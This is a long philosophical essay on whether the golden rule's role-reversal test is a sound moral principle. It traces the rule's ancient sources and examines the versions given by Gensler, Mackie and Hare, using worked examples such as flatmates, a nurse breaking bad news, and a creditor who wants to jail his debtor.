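# The role-reversal test in ethics: is "would I be fine if the tables were turned?" a sound moral principle?

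## What the test asks and where it comes from

The role-reversal test is a way of judging how one person treats another. You ask whether you would accept the same act if you were in the position of the person being treated that way. This question is the core of the golden rule, the precept to treat others as you would want them to treat you. Most people first encounter it as children, when a parent says, "How would you like it if she did that to you?"

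Suppose two people, Tom and Ana, share a flat. Tom plays music at night while Ana is trying to sleep, but complains when she does the same to him. He thinks his noise is fine and hers isn't. To run the test, he imagines trying to sleep in Ana's room while his music plays, and finds that he would object. He can then turn his music down, or decide that night-time noise comes with sharing a flat and stop complaining about hers. Or he can point to a difference between the two cases. Perhaps he only plays on nights before Ana's days off, while she plays on nights before his six o'clock shift. He can't keep both judgements if his only defence is that one lot of music is his.

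### The two forms of the golden rule

The golden rule has a positive form, to treat others as you would want them to treat you, and a negative form, often called the silver rule, not to treat them as you would not want them to treat you. The negative form was recorded earlier. *Confucian golden rule* gives the Analects, the collected sayings of Confucius (551–479 BCE), as the most ancient source. In it, a student asks Confucius for one word to guide a whole life. He offers *shu*, translated as "altruism" or "reciprocity", and explains it as not doing to others what you don't want them to do to you.

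Some four or five centuries later the rabbi Hillel gave nearly the same answer. *Shabbat 31a-b* (2012) retells the Talmudic story, in which a gentile offers to convert if someone can teach him the entire Torah while he stands on one foot. Hillel accepts him and replies: "That which is hateful to you do not do to another". Jesus gives the best-known positive version in the Sermon on the Mount, in the first-century Gospel of Matthew (7:12): "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you". English preachers began to speak of a "golden rule" only in the early 1600s.

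The negative form seems to demand less of Tom than the positive one. It requires him to stop the music, but it doesn't obviously oblige him to get out of bed and open the door when Ana has lost her keys. The positive form does, since he would want her to open it for him. Plaks (2015), in *Shining Ideal and Uncertain Reality*, describes a widely held view along these lines, on which the positive wording expresses a higher and more demanding ideal and the negative wording a pact of non-interference. He also gives the case for ranking the negative wording higher, on the grounds that someone who starts from what he would like to receive may impose his own preferences on other people, whereas a ban on unwelcome treatment protects them from this.

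Plaks doubts that the difference in grammar matters this much, and his textual evidence is good. The same traditions switch freely between the positive and negative forms. The Didache, an early Christian manual, puts the command to love your neighbour beside the negative rule, and Mencius, Confucius's successor, urges people to practise *shu* actively and vigorously. There is also a philosophical reason for doubt, since leaving Ana on the doorstep is a way of treating her, and one that Tom would hate if it were done to him. If failing to help someone counts as doing something to them, the negative form demands nearly as much as the positive.

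The early versions differ more in who counts as "others". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule*, people in the traditional cultures that produced the rule read it as covering relevant others: kin, neighbours, and members of one's own class or sect. On that reading, a person could keep the rule and still treat outsiders badly.

Jain and Buddhist teachers drew the circle far wider, and did so early. In the *Acaranga Sutra*, which Jacobi translated in 1884, a Jain scripture that tradition dates to the fifth century BCE, opponents declare that there is no wrong in killing or tormenting living beings. The teachers' advice is to ask each of them whether pain is pleasant to him or unpleasant. Once he gives the obvious answer, the reply is that all living beings find it unpleasant too, and fear it. The *Sutrakritanga*, in Jacobi's 1895 translation, tells the monk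 to treat all creatures in the world as he would want to fare himself, and the lecture's list of living beings takes in grass, trees and corn, and even lives in earth, water, fire and wind. The Buddhist verses on violence in Buddharakkhita's translation, *Dandavagga*, condemn killing on the ground that everyone fears death, and ask the reader to see this by "putting oneself in the place of another". They go on to speak of "other beings who also desire happiness". (Whether an animal really can take the other role is a question that philosophers still dispute.)

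The fullest early argument comes in *The People of Bamboo Gate*, a discourse in which the Buddha addresses householders who have told him they want children, sandalwood, gold and a good rebirth. He starts from what each of them already cares about and gives reasoning that each can follow in the first person. I love life and hate pain, so I would find it disagreeable if someone killed me. Another person who feels the same way would find it just as disagreeable if I killed him. What is disagreeable to me is disagreeable to others, so how can I inflict it on them? He then applies the same reasoning to theft, adultery, lying, divisive speech, harsh speech and idle chatter.

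The argument combines two separate claims, a factual one that the other party minds what I mind, and a moral one that I shouldn't inflict on others what I would mind myself. The factual claim is about as certain as such a claim can be when the act is killing, but much less certain when it is idle chatter, which many people enjoy.

### Why the test is not a rule of exchange

Many writers call the golden rule an "ethic of reciprocity", but the label is misleading because reciprocity usually means exchange, returning good for good or harm for harm. Under a rule of exchange, what I owe you depends on what you have done for me. The role-reversal test has no such condition. Tom has to ask whether he would accept the noise in Ana's place even if she has been a dreadful flatmate or only moved in yesterday.

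Tullberg (2012), in *The Golden Rule of Benevolence versus the Silver Rule of Reciprocity*, sets out the logic of exchange precisely, because he prefers it. Person A does B a favour, at a cost to A and with a benefit to B. Later B does something for A in return. The arrangement works if each of them gains on balance:

- for A, the benefit of B's favour minus the cost of A's own is greater than zero;
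- for B, the benefit of A's favour minus the cost of B's own is greater than zero.

If B takes the favour and gives nothing back, A stops. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested a strategy of this kind, tit-for-tat, in computer simulations of a repeated game in which two players can each cooperate or cheat. The strategy is to cooperate on the first move and afterwards to do whatever the other player did last. Tullberg's slogan for it is "do unto others as they do unto you", which sounds very like the golden rule and recommends something quite different. (He calls this the "silver rule", a name that most writers keep for the negative form.)

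The role-reversal test and an exchange rule differ over people who will never return your help. A tourist on her last day in your city, who can do nothing for you now or later, asks you the way to the station. An exchange rule gives you no reason to help her, except perhaps the good opinion of bystanders. The role-reversal test does, since you would want directions if you were lost. Luke's Gospel makes the same point by surrounding the Golden Rule with examples of giving without return: "If you love those who love you, what credit is that to you?"

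Tullberg thinks this is what is wrong with the golden rule. Someone who keeps giving to a cheat loses by it and also encourages the cheat, so other people suffer later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says people often confuse the rule with turning the other cheek and loving one's neighbour as oneself, which are separate precepts that demand much more altruism. But it acknowledges that the rule tells us to treat well even those who mistreat us, and that here the rule "asks too much". It recommends following Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who condemned wrongs openly but took no revenge on the people who committed them.

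Tullberg's objection looks weaker once we apply the test to his cheat. Suppose Tom has borrowed money from Ana three times and never repaid it. To decide whether she must lend to him again, Ana can ask what she would accept if she were the one who hadn't repaid, and she may well conclude that a refusal would be fair. The situation she imagines herself in includes his record. But she can't use his failure to repay as an excuse to treat him in ways she would reject in that situation. So she may owe Tom decent treatment that he will never return, without owing him another loan.

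Confucius separated the two ideas in much the same way. In a passage of the Analects that Plaks discusses, Confucius declines to repay injury with kindness, and would instead repay injury with justice and kindness with kindness. Evidently he didn't think *shu* settled how to treat people who do wrong.

### Some terms

When Tom defends his own noise and condemns Ana's, he is doing what philosophers call special pleading. This means exempting yourself, or your group, from a standard without a reason that you would accept from others. Tullberg, a critic of the golden rule, suggests that the rule is popular partly because some people take it only as a ban on special pleading.

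Tom escapes the charge if he can find a morally relevant difference, which means a general feature of the two cases that justifies judging them differently. His six o'clock shift might be one. Because the feature must be general, if an early shift is a good reason for quiet, it is a good reason for anyone who has one, including Ana when her rota changes next month. "But it's me" cannot qualify, because it picks out a person rather than a feature that someone else could share.

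Both ideas rest on universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgement about one case be made about every case with the same general features, whoever is in it. The proverb about the goose and the gander expresses much the same idea. The role-reversal test is easily confused with the question "what if everybody did that?", but it is about somebody doing this to you as things actually stand, not about a world in which everyone does it at once. If everyone in the flat stayed up playing music, nobody would be asleep and perhaps nobody would mind, but Tom's music is still a problem tonight because Ana is in bed.

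Impartiality, finally, means giving no extra weight to someone's interests merely because of who they are. In a weaker sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) takes from the philosopher Bernard Gert, you are impartial towards a group in some respect if what you do in that respect isn't influenced by which of its members gain or lose. Being impartial in this sense doesn't by itself make an act right or wrong. A murderer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity may be impartial about their religion. A father who tosses a coin to decide which son inherits an heirloom is impartial between them, but he wrongs one of them if he had already promised it to him.

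Moral impartiality also need not mean treating everyone alike. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Brad Hooker distinguishes between using impartial concern to guide each decision directly and using it to assess the rules people live by. A rule that parents should look after their own children first could pass when impartial concern is used to assess rules. It could also pass the role-reversal test, since most parents accept that other parents do the same.

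### What "sound" could mean

Whether the test is a sound moral principle depends on what it is used for, and its critics and defenders often have different uses in mind.

The test's most modest use is as a consistency check, which can rule judgements out but can't show that any of them is right. Gensler, its most thorough recent defender, sees it roughly this way, and holds in *Ethics and the Golden Rule* that most objections rest on misunderstandings. McCullough (2019), in *The Golden Rule*, describes Gensler's four-step procedure: knowing the facts, imagining yourself in the other's place, testing whether your action fits with how you would want to be treated there, and then acting. The flatmates show the limits of such a check. If Tom honestly stops minding Ana's noise, he passes, but Ana still can't sleep. Santa Clara University's *Consistency and Ethics* adds the case of people who treat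 others as badly as they treat themselves, and concludes that ethics requires consistency but also more. To discredit the test as a check, a critic would need a case that is harder to find, in which a judgement is correct even though the person making it could not accept it with the roles reversed and has no relevant difference to point to.

Some people want the test to be a sufficient guide to right action, so that one could do what passes and avoid what fails. One clear failure counts against using it this way, and critics have offered many. Philosophy Now's *The Not So Golden Rule* objects that the rule, taken literally, ignores differences in people's relationships and circumstances. Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Revisited* retells Kant's example of a person who would gladly go without help if that excused him from ever giving any. Gensler says the rule leads reliably to right action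 only in combination with other things, such as knowledge.

A stronger claim is that the test sums up all of morality. Hillel told his convert that the one sentence was the entire Torah, and Matthew's verse ends by calling the rule the law and the prophets. Mill found in it "the complete spirit of the ethics of utility". Cofnas, in *The Golden Rule*, counts Hobbes, Mill and Parfit among the philosophers who have treated it as the cornerstone of morality, an affirmation of impartiality, or both. Plaks points out that the religious versions of the claim leave out the creation of the world, the acceptance of God's commandments, and the ritual order that mattered so much to Confucius. He suspects that the teachers meant to provoke their listeners out of complacent belief. That seems right, at least for Hillel, who added that the rest was commentary and sent the man to study it. Taken literally,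 the claim is false if even one duty has nobody on the receiving end, and Gensler himself argues against it.

One can also value the test as a habit of thought without defending it as a theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans toward this view. It describes the rule's main role as psychological, reminding us how self-absorbed we ordinarily are, and treats its use in raising children as perhaps the most important measure of its worth. McCullough, a psychologist, is "not totally satisfied" with the rule as an overarching guide to life but likes that it makes other people's welfare a primary concern. Philosophers' counterexamples do little to weaken this view. It depends on evidence about what people do when they try to imagine the other side, which they may do badly.

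## What is reversed, and what counts as accepting the result

The question "How would you like it if she did that to you?" is ambiguous about how much of the other person's situation you take on when you imagine changing places. It is also ambiguous about whether the act passes only if you would want the treatment, or if you would put up with it, or if you would merely think it allowed. Two people can test the same act and get opposite answers because they interpret the question differently on these points.

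Suppose a nurse called Ruth has to tell a patient, Martin, that his cancer has spread. If the news were about her, Ruth would want to hear all of it at once, including survival figures. Martin has told the staff that he wants bad news in small steps, and no figures unless he asks. He had an operation yesterday, he is frightened, and his wife is an hour away. Ruth is inclined to tell him everything now.

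### How much changes places

Ruth could imagine herself in Martin's bed with her own tastes, needs and circumstances unchanged. She would be glad to be given the news straight, so she would conclude that the act passes. Gensler's *Introduction to Logic* (2017) states this literal form of the test as a conditional: if you want X to do something to you, then do it to X. It often gives sensible advice, since someone who wants Lucy to be kind to him will be kind to Lucy. But it also implies that a man with good hearing should not raise his voice to a father who is hard of hearing, and that a patient who wants the surgeon to remove his appendix should remove the surgeon's.

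Nobody can apply the literal form with complete strictness. Ruth has to imagine having cancer, or there would be no news to give her, and she then has no obvious reason to leave out yesterday's operation and the fear. If she imagines herself in all of Martin's circumstances but keeps her own preferences, she would still want the figures, though she might now prefer to hear them in an hour, with her husband beside her.

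In the same-situation form, you also imagine having the other party's wants. Gensler's example is a waiter who hates broccoli and whose customer orders it. The waiter has to imagine liking broccoli, ordering it and being served it. Likewise, Ruth has to imagine dreading the figures and having asked the staff to keep them from her. Her own liking for bluntness then no longer affects the result, which is the usual answer to George Bernard Shaw's complaint that other people's tastes may differ from yours.

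"Same" can mean exactly similar, where Ruth takes on all of Martin's features, or relevantly similar, where she takes on those she thinks are or might be relevant. Gensler says either will do. Only the second is usable in practice, but it lets Ruth choose which features count. If she dismisses Martin's request as nerves and leaves it out, she is most of the way back to the literal form while believing she has imagined herself in his place.

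### Wanting, consenting and judging permissible

Being "fine with" an act can mean wanting it, consenting to it or judging it permissible. Gensler's test uses consent, and in his sense you consent to something if you don't inwardly object to it. In his chess example, you would object to the idea of your opponent beating you by cheating, but not to the idea of her beating you fairly, even though you want to win.

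The table gives Ruth's answers about one act, telling the patient everything now.

| What Ruth takes on | Does she want it? | Does she consent to it? | Does she judge it permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's place only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His place and circumstances | No, she would rather wait for her husband | Yes | Yes |
| His place, circumstances and wants | No | No | Depends on what she thinks nurses owe patients |

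The middle row shows why requiring someone to want the result is too strict. Ruth would prefer to wait, but she wouldn't hold it against a nurse who told her straight away. If people could do only what the other party would want, nobody could win at chess or turn down a job applicant.

Reading "accept" as "judge permissible" has the opposite fault. Ruth may hold that nurses owe every patient the full facts, whatever the patient says he would like. If so, she will judge the blunt approach permissible in her own case too, but imagining herself as Martin has added nothing, because she has only applied a rule she already held. On this reading the test is just universalizability. It can detect special pleading, but someone who applies a harsh rule to everyone, including themselves, will still pass.

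Requiring consent makes the test harder to pass, because Ruth might object to the treatment even though her rule allows it. What she believes would then conflict with what she can accept, and Gensler's version of the test depends on such conflicts.

### Answering now and answering then

Ruth can say what she now thinks of the imagined case, or predict what she would say if she were in it. These answers have agreed so far, but they could differ if Martin had to decide by tomorrow whether to have a second operation and couldn't decide sensibly without the figures he doesn't want to hear. If Ruth were Martin, she would ask the nurse not to reveal them. Speaking today, she might well say, "If I'm ever in that state, tell me anyway."

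In *A Kantian Argument Against Abortion*, Gensler (1986) holds that the test depends only on your present attitude to being treated that way. If a thief robbed you in your sleep, you wouldn't object at the time, because you would be unconscious. But you object now, while awake, to anyone doing it, and that is enough for the act to fail the test. The same goes for ignoring a person's will after his death.

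Gensler's later book adds a case in which predicting what you would want in the other person's position would forbid too much, whereas in the earlier cases it would allow too much. A two-year-old keeps putting his fingers into electrical outlets, and nothing milder than punishment stops him. If you were in his position, knowing nothing about electricity, you wouldn't want to be punished. But you can be willing now for your own parents to have punished you for the same thing, since it would probably have saved your life.

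The difference is one of logical scope. Let W stand for "I am willing that", R for "our situations are reversed" and A for "you do this to me". The test concerns

- W(if R, then A), which is a willingness I have today towards a conditional,

and people often confuse it with

- if R, then W(A), which is a forecast of what I would be willing to accept after the swap.

The drawback of using the present answer is that Ruth's own liking for bluntness, which she set aside when she took on Martin's wants, may have influenced her judgement of them. "Tell me anyway" is what somebody who likes bluntness would say. Still, using the forecast looks worse as a general rule, because the other party's wishes would then settle every case, even when the other party is a toddler.

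### Gensler's theorem and procedure

Gensler's full version is "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." Its content is a ban on combining an act with an attitude:

- I do A to another person.
- I am unwilling that, if I were in the same situation, someone do A to me.

Gensler defines an exactly similar situation in terms of universal properties, which are properties you can describe without evaluative words, proper names, or pointer words such as "I" and "this". "Stealing a new computer from one's neighbour" and "having an agent with blue eyes" are universal properties of an act, but "stealing Pat's computer" is not, because it names Pat. Every act has a complete description in such terms, though it may be too long to write down. To reverse a case in which you do A to someone, you imagine her doing A to you in a way that fits the complete description of your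 act. You then have all her general features and she has all yours, and you have also swapped places in the relationship between you.

Gensler derives the golden rule from two requirements, conscientiousness and impartiality. Conscientiousness means keeping your actions, resolutions and desires in line with your moral beliefs. Impartiality, as he uses the term, means respecting universalizability by making the same judgement about relevantly similar acts, whoever is involved.

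1. If you are conscientious, you believe that it is all right for you to steal her bicycle.
2. If you are also impartial, you believe that it would be all right for someone to steal yours if you were in the same situation.
3. If you are conscientious about that belief too, you are willing for someone to steal yours if you were in the same situation.

A thief who isn't willing has therefore failed to be conscientious or failed to be impartial.

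Gensler also gives a symbolic proof of the result. It runs to thirty-five lines, most of them on the second step. Suppose that you do A to X but don't accept that X may do A to you in the exactly reversed case. By acting, you commit yourself to the view that the act is all right. If it is all right, it has some set of universal properties, G, such that any act with those properties is all right, whether actual or imagined. The complete description of your act, H, must include G. In the reversed case, X's act towards you fits H, so it has G and is all right. X may therefore do it to you, which contradicts the assumption.

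The logic is sound, so any doubt must be about the premises. According to Gensler, almost all moral philosophers accept universalizability. The step from "this is all right" to "you may do this to me" is more contentious. Gensler also assumes, and doesn't prove, that we ought to be consistent in these ways. He leaves open whether that is because consistency is a rational being's first duty, because God commands it, or because inconsistent people have less self-respect. He adds that the duty doesn't hold if someone is unable to be consistent or if consistency would bring disaster. In the 1986 paper he imagines a reader who doesn't care about consistency, and replies that no argument could persuade such a person, who could accept all its premises and still reject the conclusion.

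The test comes third in Gensler's four-step procedure because a person can be consistent but badly misinformed. The first step is to find out how the action would affect the other person. McCullough describes this as homework about what will help or harm one specific person. For Ruth, it means reading Martin's notes and asking him what he wants to hear. The second step is to imagine what it would be like, in his situation, to have someone do this to her. Gensler distinguishes this from merely knowing the facts, and suggests films, novels and personal experience as aids. The third step is the test itself, which asks about her present willingness: am I now willing that, if I were in the same situation, someone do this to me? Finally, she acts only in a way that she is willing for others to act towards her.

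The order of the steps matters in Ruth's case. If she skips the first two, she will test the wrong act, something like "telling a patient the truth", and it will pass easily. She can include Martin's request in her description of the act only if she has found out about it.

### Why there is no verdict on the act alone

Let D stand for "I do A to her" and C for "I consent to A in the reversed case". Gensler's rule is then:

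not (D and not-C)

We can't conclude anything about D from this until we know whether C is true. Someone in the forbidden combination can get out of it by giving up the act or by coming to consent, and either change satisfies the rule.

To get further, you have to add a fact about somebody's attitudes. In his 1986 paper, Gensler adds that most people don't consent to the idea of others stealing from them in normal circumstances, and concludes that most people can't consistently think stealing is normally permissible. This shows only that they can't hold the view consistently, not that the view is false, and Gensler accepts that the conclusion doesn't apply to a person who wouldn't mind losing his property.

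Gensler presents the lack of a verdict as an advantage. In his example, a woman called Electra mistakenly believes that electric shocks are pleasant. The literal form requires her to shock people, since she would like them to shock her. Gensler's version forbids only the combination of shocking others and being unwilling to be shocked herself. This is an improvement, because it doesn't require her to shock anyone, but it doesn't forbid the shocks either, since she is willing to receive them. Gensler's remedy is to correct her beliefs, perhaps by giving her a small shock.

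Passing the test doesn't mean you should do the act either, because you can consistently consent both to an act and to its omission. Ruth may be equally willing for a nurse to begin telling her in small steps this morning or to wait until her husband arrives. Both options then pass the test, and Ruth still has to choose between them.

In the 1986 paper, Gensler himself takes the other option and changes the attitude. The paper argues that most people don't consent to the idea of their mothers having aborted them, and so can't consistently think abortion normally permissible. The same argument might seem to rule out contraception, since people might be just as unhappy at the idea of their parents never having conceived them. Gensler admits to this reaction. But he can't accept a general ban on preventing conception, which he thinks would lead to an overpopulated world of starving people, so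 he keeps the judgement that contraception is permissible and revises the reaction. Wilson (1988), in *On a Kantian Argument Against Abortion*, objects that the consequences of a ban decided this, not the demand for consistency. He seems to be right, and the point applies beyond reproduction. When an act and an attitude conflict, consistency requires you to change one of them, but you need other reasons to decide which.

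### Is consent the right attitude?

Wilson mainly objects to the step from thinking an act permissible to consenting to it. He says it isn't morally wrong for someone to put sugar in my coffee or for a stranger to start a conversation with me, but I may not consent to either. I don't like sweet coffee, for example. So I can consistently think an act permissible and refuse it for myself. Wilson would accept the step if "all right" meant "obligatory" rather than "permissible", but the argument would then show only that certain acts are not obligatory, which is a much weaker result.

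The definition of consent in Gensler's later book offers an answer. If consenting to something only means not objecting to it, you can dislike sugar in your coffee and still consent to someone putting it there, just as you can dislike losing at chess without objecting to being beaten. The same-situation form also helps. If the person adding the sugar knows that you hate sweet coffee, describing her act as "putting sugar in someone's coffee" leaves out the important part, and the act is no longer obviously all right.

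Wilson anticipates a move of this kind and argues that it makes the principle empty. If approving of something just means not thinking it wrong, then "if you think it all right, you will approve of it" is a tautology. I think Gensler can answer this objection. On his account, believing that an act is all right means taking something to be true, whereas consenting to it is an attitude of the will, accepting "you may do this to me". People do have one without the other. A landlord may sincerely believe that evicting tenants at a week's notice is fair, and be outraged when his own landlord does it to him. He is violating a principle that requires his belief and his reaction to be consistent, so the principle isn't a tautology.

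Even with Wilson's objection taken into account, the test can be hard to apply, because it now depends on telling a real objection from mere dislike, and the two can feel alike. When Ruth imagines hearing the figures and winces, she has to decide whether she is condemning the nurse or only hates the news.

Wilson also argues that it makes no sense to consent to the past. You can consent to someone taking ten dollars from your pocket if she is about to, but not if she already has. He says consent makes sense only if the event is still possible, you have some say over it, and it is somebody's action. He is right about permission. But requiring this kind of consent would rule out nearly every use of the role-reversal test, since Ruth is never going to be Martin and has no say over what happens to an imaginary patient. The test needs an attitude that people can take towards past and imaginary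 events. Objecting is one such attitude, since most of us object to thefts that happened years ago.

His remaining worry is about who X can be. If you think it all right to do A to X, must you consent to having A done to you even when X is a mouse? Xu, in *Reply to A Kantian Argument Against Abortion*, extends the question to yogurt, since people think it fine to eat yogurt without consenting to be eaten themselves. Xu suggests that Gensler could limit the principle to rational beings and those with the potential to become rational. That would exclude yogurt, but only by deciding who counts before applying the test, so the test can't be the reason for counting them.

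### Can anyone imagine being someone else?

Gensler wants us to imagine the other person's place vividly and accurately, but the philosopher Dan Flores thinks accuracy is impossible. He illustrates this with the film *Being John Malkovich*, in which a character called Craig crawls through a small door and experiences whatever the actor John Malkovich experiences. If Craig has exactly Malkovich's experiences, including his reactions to them, nothing distinguishes Craig from Malkovich. If Craig is still aware of being Craig, he isn't having Malkovich's experiences. So no one can be himself and also be exactly in another person's place. We could relax the demand and have you take on only the features you think relevant, but Flores replies that this is no longer accuracy in the normal sense of the word.

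His argument does raise a problem for the exactly similar reading, because if Ruth takes on all of Martin's features, it is hard to say what makes the imagined patient Ruth. But the test only requires her to know enough about Martin's experiences to have an attitude towards the case, not to have them herself, and such knowledge comes in degrees. A dentist who has never had an abscess can know that it hurts, roughly how much, and that the patient wants it to stop. Gensler asks for awareness only "as far as practically possible".

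He also rephrases the question to avoid the puzzle about identity. In the 1986 paper, he describes a pregnant woman considering a drug that would blind her child. She might ask how she feels about the idea of her own mother having blinded her before birth. If someone doubts that she and the fetus were the same individual, she can instead ask how she feels about the idea of her mother having taken the drug while pregnant. Ruth can similarly ask whether she objects to a nurse giving the figures to a frightened woman who has begged not to hear them. That question is easier to answer, but it loses some of the role reversal's persuasive force because the frightened woman could be anyone.

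When someone follows the rule and does something terrible, its defenders say that he had flawed desires or overlooked a fact. Flores argues that they know this only because they have already used ordinary moral principles to judge the act terrible, so the rule is unnecessary and we should study those principles instead. This objection would be decisive if the rule were supposed to be the foundation of the other principles, but Gensler denies that it replaces them. A consistency check can be useful without being a foundation. For example, it can show the landlord that his eviction policy is inconsistent with his outrage.

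### Mackie's three stages

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie classified the versions differently, into three stages of universalization. Each stage excludes more of the differences people use to favour themselves.

The first stage is universalizability alone, which stops special pleading but not much else. A rich man in excellent health can sincerely hold that nobody should receive free medical care, himself included, because he doesn't expect to need it.

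In the second stage, he imagines himself in the other person's place, with that person's body, abilities, money and social position. He must now ask whether he could accept his rule if he were poor and ill. R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher whose work Gensler builds on, puts this kind of question to a creditor who wants to jail his debtor. But the rich man still keeps his own tastes and ideals. If he despises dependence, he may answer that he would rather die than live on charity even if he were poor, and he passes the test again.

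At the third stage he has to take account of other people's tastes, values and ideals as well, including those he doesn't share. He looks for a rule acceptable from both their points of view and his own. Since people's ideals conflict, he can usually hope only for a compromise.

Ruth passes the first stage if she would let any nurse be equally blunt with her. She probably passes the second, because she would still want the figures if she were ill and frightened. At the third, she has to give weight to Martin's wish to be told in small steps, which makes telling him everything at once hard to defend.

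Gensler's test falls between Mackie's second and third stages. Under it, Ruth imagines having Martin's wants, which she does not do at the second stage. But she treats those wants as facts about the case, which she judges from her present point of view, whereas at the third stage Martin's point of view counts too. Gensler's test could therefore let her override Martin when he had an operation to decide on. The third stage would at least require her to look for an arrangement he could also accept, such as giving the figures to his wife.

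Mackie's third stage also needs more argument than his first, which requires little more than consistency. The third comes close to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever best satisfies everyone's interests or preferences overall, and Mackie denied that universalizability could lead there by itself. In *Rights, utility, and universalization*, Mackie (1984) later argued that adding up preferences in this way fails to respect the separateness of persons, and proposed basic rights to protect each individual's interests. Singer (1990), in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, agrees with him that analysing the meanings of words can't compel anyone to become a utilitarian, but thinks some of Mackie's own arguments can supply what is missing.

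## Hare's argument that moral language requires the test

Gensler derives the test from the assumption that we ought to be consistent, so someone who doesn't care about consistency can ignore it. R. M. Hare (1919–2002) tried to do without that assumption. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he argued that anyone who says "I ought to do this to him", and means it morally, is committed to taking the test by the meaning of "ought". On his view, someone who says this and then refuses the test is misusing the word, much as someone who calls a married man a bachelor is misusing "bachelor".

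The argument relies on Hare's view that every moral judgement is both universalizable and prescriptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he counts a statement as prescriptive if it entails at least one imperative, with the help of factual statements where necessary. On this view "You ought to return the book" entails "Return the book", so anyone who accepts the judgement also accepts the instruction.

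Hare later illustrated the idea with two hotels, in a passage that Gale quotes in *Hare's Error*. You can agree that a hotel faces the sea and still book a room elsewhere, because you may not care about a sea view. But if you agree that it is the better hotel and then choose the one across the road at the same price, you can't have meant what you said. Hare thinks the moral "ought" works like "better" in this example.

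### The debtor case

A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law lets creditors enforce their debts by putting debtors in prison, and B is considering doing this to A. If he decides to do it without claiming to be right, Hare's argument doesn't apply to him, but it does if he says that he ought to do it.

1. B judges, "I ought to put A in prison, because he won't pay me."
2. Moral judgements are universalizable, so B must also accept, "Anyone in my position ought to put his debtor in prison if the debtor won't pay."
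3. C is in that position towards B, so B must accept, "C ought to put me in prison."
4. Moral judgements are prescriptive, so B must accept, "Let C put me in prison."
5. B is not prepared to accept this, because he badly wants to stay out of prison.
6. B therefore can't accept the judgement he started with.

Hare says the argument needs facts, logic and inclinations, and usually imagination as well. If B didn't mind what happened to himself or anyone else, line 5 would be false and he could carry on. If he had a vivid imagination but wasn't ready to universalize, picturing A's misery might only make him enjoy it more.

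The argument requires B to give up the claim that he ought to jail A, but it doesn't show that he ought to let A off. Hare thinks nobody can derive an "ought" from the fact that B dislikes prison, and his argument doesn't do so. The dislike only explains why B can't sincerely accept line 4.

C doesn't have to exist, because the argument works just as well with an imaginary case in which B owes money exactly as A does. The argument therefore doesn't depend on fear of retaliation, and even a real C might never find out what B did to A. Hare, like Gensler after him, asks for B's present opinion of the reversed case. Lemasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability* that if Hare asked what B would say as the debtor, B could reply that this opinion is only hypothetical and has nothing to do with what he thinks now.

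### B's ways out

B could use "ought" in a weaker sense. He might say that he is justified in jailing A but C isn't justified in jailing him, and decline to give any reason for the difference. Hare would answer that this isn't a moral justification. Or B might universalize without prescribing, agreeing that C ought to jail him while still hoping that C doesn't. Hare answers that if this "ought" has no bearing on what anyone should do about B, it also has no bearing on what B should do about A, so it can't support jailing A.

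The second answer is too quick. A driver caught speeding may think the police ought to fine him and still hope they let him off. He isn't misusing the word "ought", and his opinion still affects what he does, since he may vote for speed limits and pay the fine without complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about the grammar, since "You ought to do it" doesn't seem to entail "Do it" any more than "He ought to be home by now" entails that he is home. Hare replied that "ought" aspires to the status of "must", and that people have to use it that way when they reason carefully about morals. That sounds more like advice on how to use the word than a description of how people use it.

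Hare concedes that B can also escape the argument by declining to make any moral judgement, or by saying that it is morally indifferent whether he jails A. Hare can object only to someone who does this selectively, judging other people's conduct freely but not his own. Such a person must explain what makes the cases different.

Hare concedes more here than he seems to notice. B has no need to claim that he *ought* to jail A. People who treat others harshly usually claim only that they may. If B says "I may jail A", he is committed to "C may jail me", but a permission is not an imperative, and so line 4 doesn't follow. (Wilson's quarrel with Gensler was over a similar step, from thinking an act permissible to consenting to it.)

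Lemasters reports that Hare thought B would most likely respond in another way, by claiming a morally relevant difference between the two debts. For example, B might say that A is black and he himself is white. Hare tells B to imagine a case identical to this one except that B is black and his creditor is white. If B objects to prison in that case, he doesn't really believe that skin colour settles the matter. Hare also invented a story for anyone who does believe it. A Soviet institute has bred a highly infectious bacillus that turns white skin permanently black and black skin white, and its agents are spreading it wherever there is racial conflict. Someone who thinks that colour alone justifies oppression must say that, if he catches the disease, the people he used to oppress may now oppress him and all his formerly white friends.

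This method has the advantage of not needing an agreed list of relevant features. Hare distrusted such lists because ancient Sparta or the South Africa of his day might have drawn up different ones. B may treat any general feature he likes as relevant, provided he is ready to do the same when somebody else has it and he is the one who suffers.

### The fanatic

B may believe so firmly that debtors belong in prison that he accepts the same for himself. Hare calls such a person a fanatic. His most extreme example is a Nazi who wants the Jews exterminated and sincerely agrees that he should die in a gas chamber himself if he turns out to be Jewish.

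The fanatic accepts his own destruction for the sake of an ideal, whatever he would want as the victim and even if nobody benefits. Merely accepting a rule that might hurt you isn't fanatical. Someone who supports compulsory vaccination knows he could be one of the few people who will have serious side effects, but he would rather run that small risk than go without the protection.

In 1963 Hare admitted that logic couldn't rule out fanaticism, since it is possible to want anything. He thought it enough that hardly anyone who understood what fanaticism involved would choose it. His main example was white rule in South Africa. A man might be so horrified by mixed marriages that he would live in a police state to prevent them, but to pass the test he must also be willing to live there in the condition he intends for black people, liable to arbitrary arrest because of his skin colour and to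 slaughter if he protests. Hare thought very few would agree to this. Those few could maintain the system only because a great many others supported them without thinking it through, supposing that black people didn't mind or that science had shown black people to be inferior. These are claims of fact that scientists could refute.

This is a reasonable defence of the test as a practical tool, but it depends on a guess about how many people are fanatics. Anyone who has no other answer to the argument can also claim to be one. If B says he would accept prison in A's place, nobody can make him prove it.

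### Do moral judgements have to universalize?

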